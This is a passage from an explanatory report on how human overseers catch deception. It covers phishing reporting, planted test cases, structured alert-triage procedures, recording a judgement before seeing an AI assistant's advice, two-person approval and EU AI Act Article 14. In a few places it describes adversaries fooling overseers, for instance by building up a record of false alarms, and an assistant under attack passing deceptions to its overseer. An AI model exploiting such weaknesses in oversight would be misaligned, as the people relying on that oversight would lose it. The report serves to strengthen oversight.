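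The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, the first probably within five minutes. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving about 1.5 a day for the IT staff. Coworkers' reports give a finance worker some protection from mass phishing, but none from an email that nobody else receives.

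All four trials measured how people handled suspicious emails. None tested whether training can get an overseer to follow a fixed procedure, such as calling the supplier before every change of bank details. Teaching overseers to follow such procedures may be a better use of training time than teaching them to spot fakes.

### Planted test cases

Training also does little about the prevalence paradox, in which people miss a larger share of attacks as attacks become rarer. Airports address this with *threat image projection*. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback they would seldom get from real threats, which are so rare.

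Whether planting threats counters the effect of rarity depends on why people miss rare threats. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes two causes. When threats are rare, people become less willing to report one, which lowers both hits and false alarms, and they look at fewer objects in each image. Planted threats might make screeners search more thoroughly, which would take more time, or only make them readier to report, which would produce more false alarms.

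That drawback can be large. In the earlier email filter example, 2.4 attacks and 240 harmless emails reached an overseer who used the best possible threshold. Suppose the organization adds 12 test attacks, and the overseer chooses a threshold as if they were real.

| | No test attacks | 12 test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks that the overseer misses | 42% | 14% |
| Successful attacks | 1.0 | 0.3 |
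| Harmless emails that the overseer reports | 9 | 44 |

The tests prevent 0.7 attacks and cause 35 more false reports. In the example, a missed attack is 20 times as bad as a false report, so the tests do more harm than good. They would do more good than harm only if a missed attack were more than about 51 times as bad. But this overseer started with the right threshold. Real overseers may drift to one that is too high, and an adversary who can get past the filter at will can exploit even a sensible one. Test cases make more sense in those situations.

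Laboratory evidence suggests that the threshold can be changed. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that several remedies failed, but that brief practice with many targets and full feedback let people keep a good threshold through later periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Evidence from working airports would be more persuasive, but the paper on threat image projection says only that the method "could" improve detection.

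Test cases also have to resemble real attacks, or overseers learn to recognize the tests. An analyst in a security operations center might dismiss a real intrusion as a drill. Simulated phishing emails are planted test cases too, but receiving one a month among hundreds of ordinary emails hardly changes how common attacks seem.

### Procedures for weighing evidence

An overseer who looks closely at a case may still judge it by a bad rule of thumb. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) tested whether a written procedure helps in *‘Give Me Structure’*. They worked with experts from a commercial security operations center in the Netherlands to draw up 13 checks in four stages. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant, looks at its history and at other alerts around it, examines the logs and the affected computer's behaviour, and then looks for evidence that an attack succeeded. The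 procedure specifies what to collect, but analysts still make the decision.

Ten junior analysts, five with the procedure and five without, assessed 200 alerts between them. Each analyst reviewed 80 of the alerts and judged which were worth escalating. The researchers scored the answers on 50 alerts that a more senior analyst had labelled.

| Correct judgements | With the procedure | Without it |
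|---|---|---|
| All scored alerts | 92% | 82% |
| Alerts worth escalating | 88.6% (39 of 44) | 65.9% (29 of 44) |
| Other alerts | 94.6% (53 of 56) | 94.6% (53 of 56) |

On the scored alerts, analysts with the procedure caught more attacks without raising more false alarms. They may have raised more false alarms on the other 150 alerts, which don't count towards the 92%. They chose to escalate in 25 of 300 judgements on those alerts, compared with 15 of 300 for analysts without the procedure. All the simulated attacks were among the scored alerts, so most of the extra escalations were probably unnecessary, although the difference could be due to chance.

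The analysts' notes show how the procedure helped. One analyst without it dismissed a real attack because the connection contained fewer than 50 packets, a threshold for a different kind of attack. Another alert was of a type that analysts were used to dismissing as false. Two analysts dismissed this one too, but an analyst with the procedure escalated it after finding a related alert, while remarking that the type was "never interesting for us". A procedure can therefore counteract the cry-wolf effect. But analysts who follow this one also check how often the same alert was false in the past, and an adversary can build up a record of false alarms by triggering the alert repeatedly.

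The result is promising but comes from only ten people. The researchers assigned them to groups by when they joined, not at random, and gave extra training to the group that used the procedure. The analyst who labelled the alerts also appears to have helped design the procedure. Nobody measured how long the procedure took, and a slow one would leave a busy team with more unread alerts.

Intelligence agencies teach a more general procedure called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Its supporters recommend it as a defence against deception because the analyst can include "the enemy is deceiving us" as a hypothesis. If a sighting of tanks in the north is equally consistent with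 a real attack and a feint, it does not help the commander choose between the two.

The method has not done well in tests. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis*, found that it reduced bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that intelligence analysts using the method, which they had just learned, were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not learned it. Correcting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaging them across people, cut the error by 61%.

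The task in that experiment involved no deceiver, so it does not directly test the claim about deception. One reason to doubt the claim is that the method gives most weight to evidence against a hypothesis, so a single convincing forgery that contradicts the truth could do a lot of damage. Averaging the analysts' judgements would not help if they had all read the same forgery.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

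An overseer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer has to form it independently, and any disagreement with the AI becomes visible. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the answer and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which could make those designs hard to keep in use.

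The extra resistance may apply to good advice as well. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first is also a fairly weak protection by itself. Chanda and colleagues had dermatology physicians answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the physicians still gave up about 35% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

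How the organization handles disagreements therefore matters. In the earlier example, an overseer who usually deferred to an assistant under attack missed 54% of deceptions. If that overseer decided first and the organization held every case that either of them found suspicious, only 18% of deceptions would get past both, assuming independent errors, because the overseer would miss 30% of the 60% that fool the assistant. Somebody would have to resolve each disagreement, which is too much work for thousands of routine alerts but may be reasonable for large payments.

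### When two approvers share one source

Many organizations require two people to approve a large payment or a sensitive change. The benefit depends on whether the two people's errors are independent, as it does for an overseer working with an AI assistant. If the same false evidence always fools both people, the second approver adds no protection against it.

Two approvers can easily end up relying on a single source, such as the same forged invoice or AI summary. A second employee on the Hong Kong video call would have seen the same fabricated colleagues. The second approver may also treat the first approver's signature as evidence that the request is genuine.

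Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews in a flight simulator were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. The crews were sharing a task, not approving each other's decisions, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second person will notice what the first missed.

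Two approvers' errors are more likely to be independent if they check different things and don't see each other's answer first. One could compare the invoice with the purchase order while the other calls the supplier on a number already on file. A thief would then have to defeat both checks. Both checks fail if the company's supplier records contain a false phone number and a false order, perhaps because an intruder changed both. Two-person approval also doubles the work and causes delays, and some approvers may take less care because they expect their colleague to catch any mistake.

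### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the article's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when it gives recommendations for people to act on.

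Article 14 also contains a two-person rule. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. Separate confirmation is useful, but two people who compare the same poor photograph with the same suggested match could still make the same mistake.

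These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

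Even then, Article 14 will not cover many of the overseers whom adversaries target. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and its high-risk list exempts software that detects financial fraud. Tools used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 14 would therefore do little for a commander, a bank employee reviewing fraud alerts or a typical security analyst.

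Article 14 also provides no evidence that any particular safeguard works. It sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, and overseers can be aware of a bias without resisting it. In the flight-simulator study, training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.
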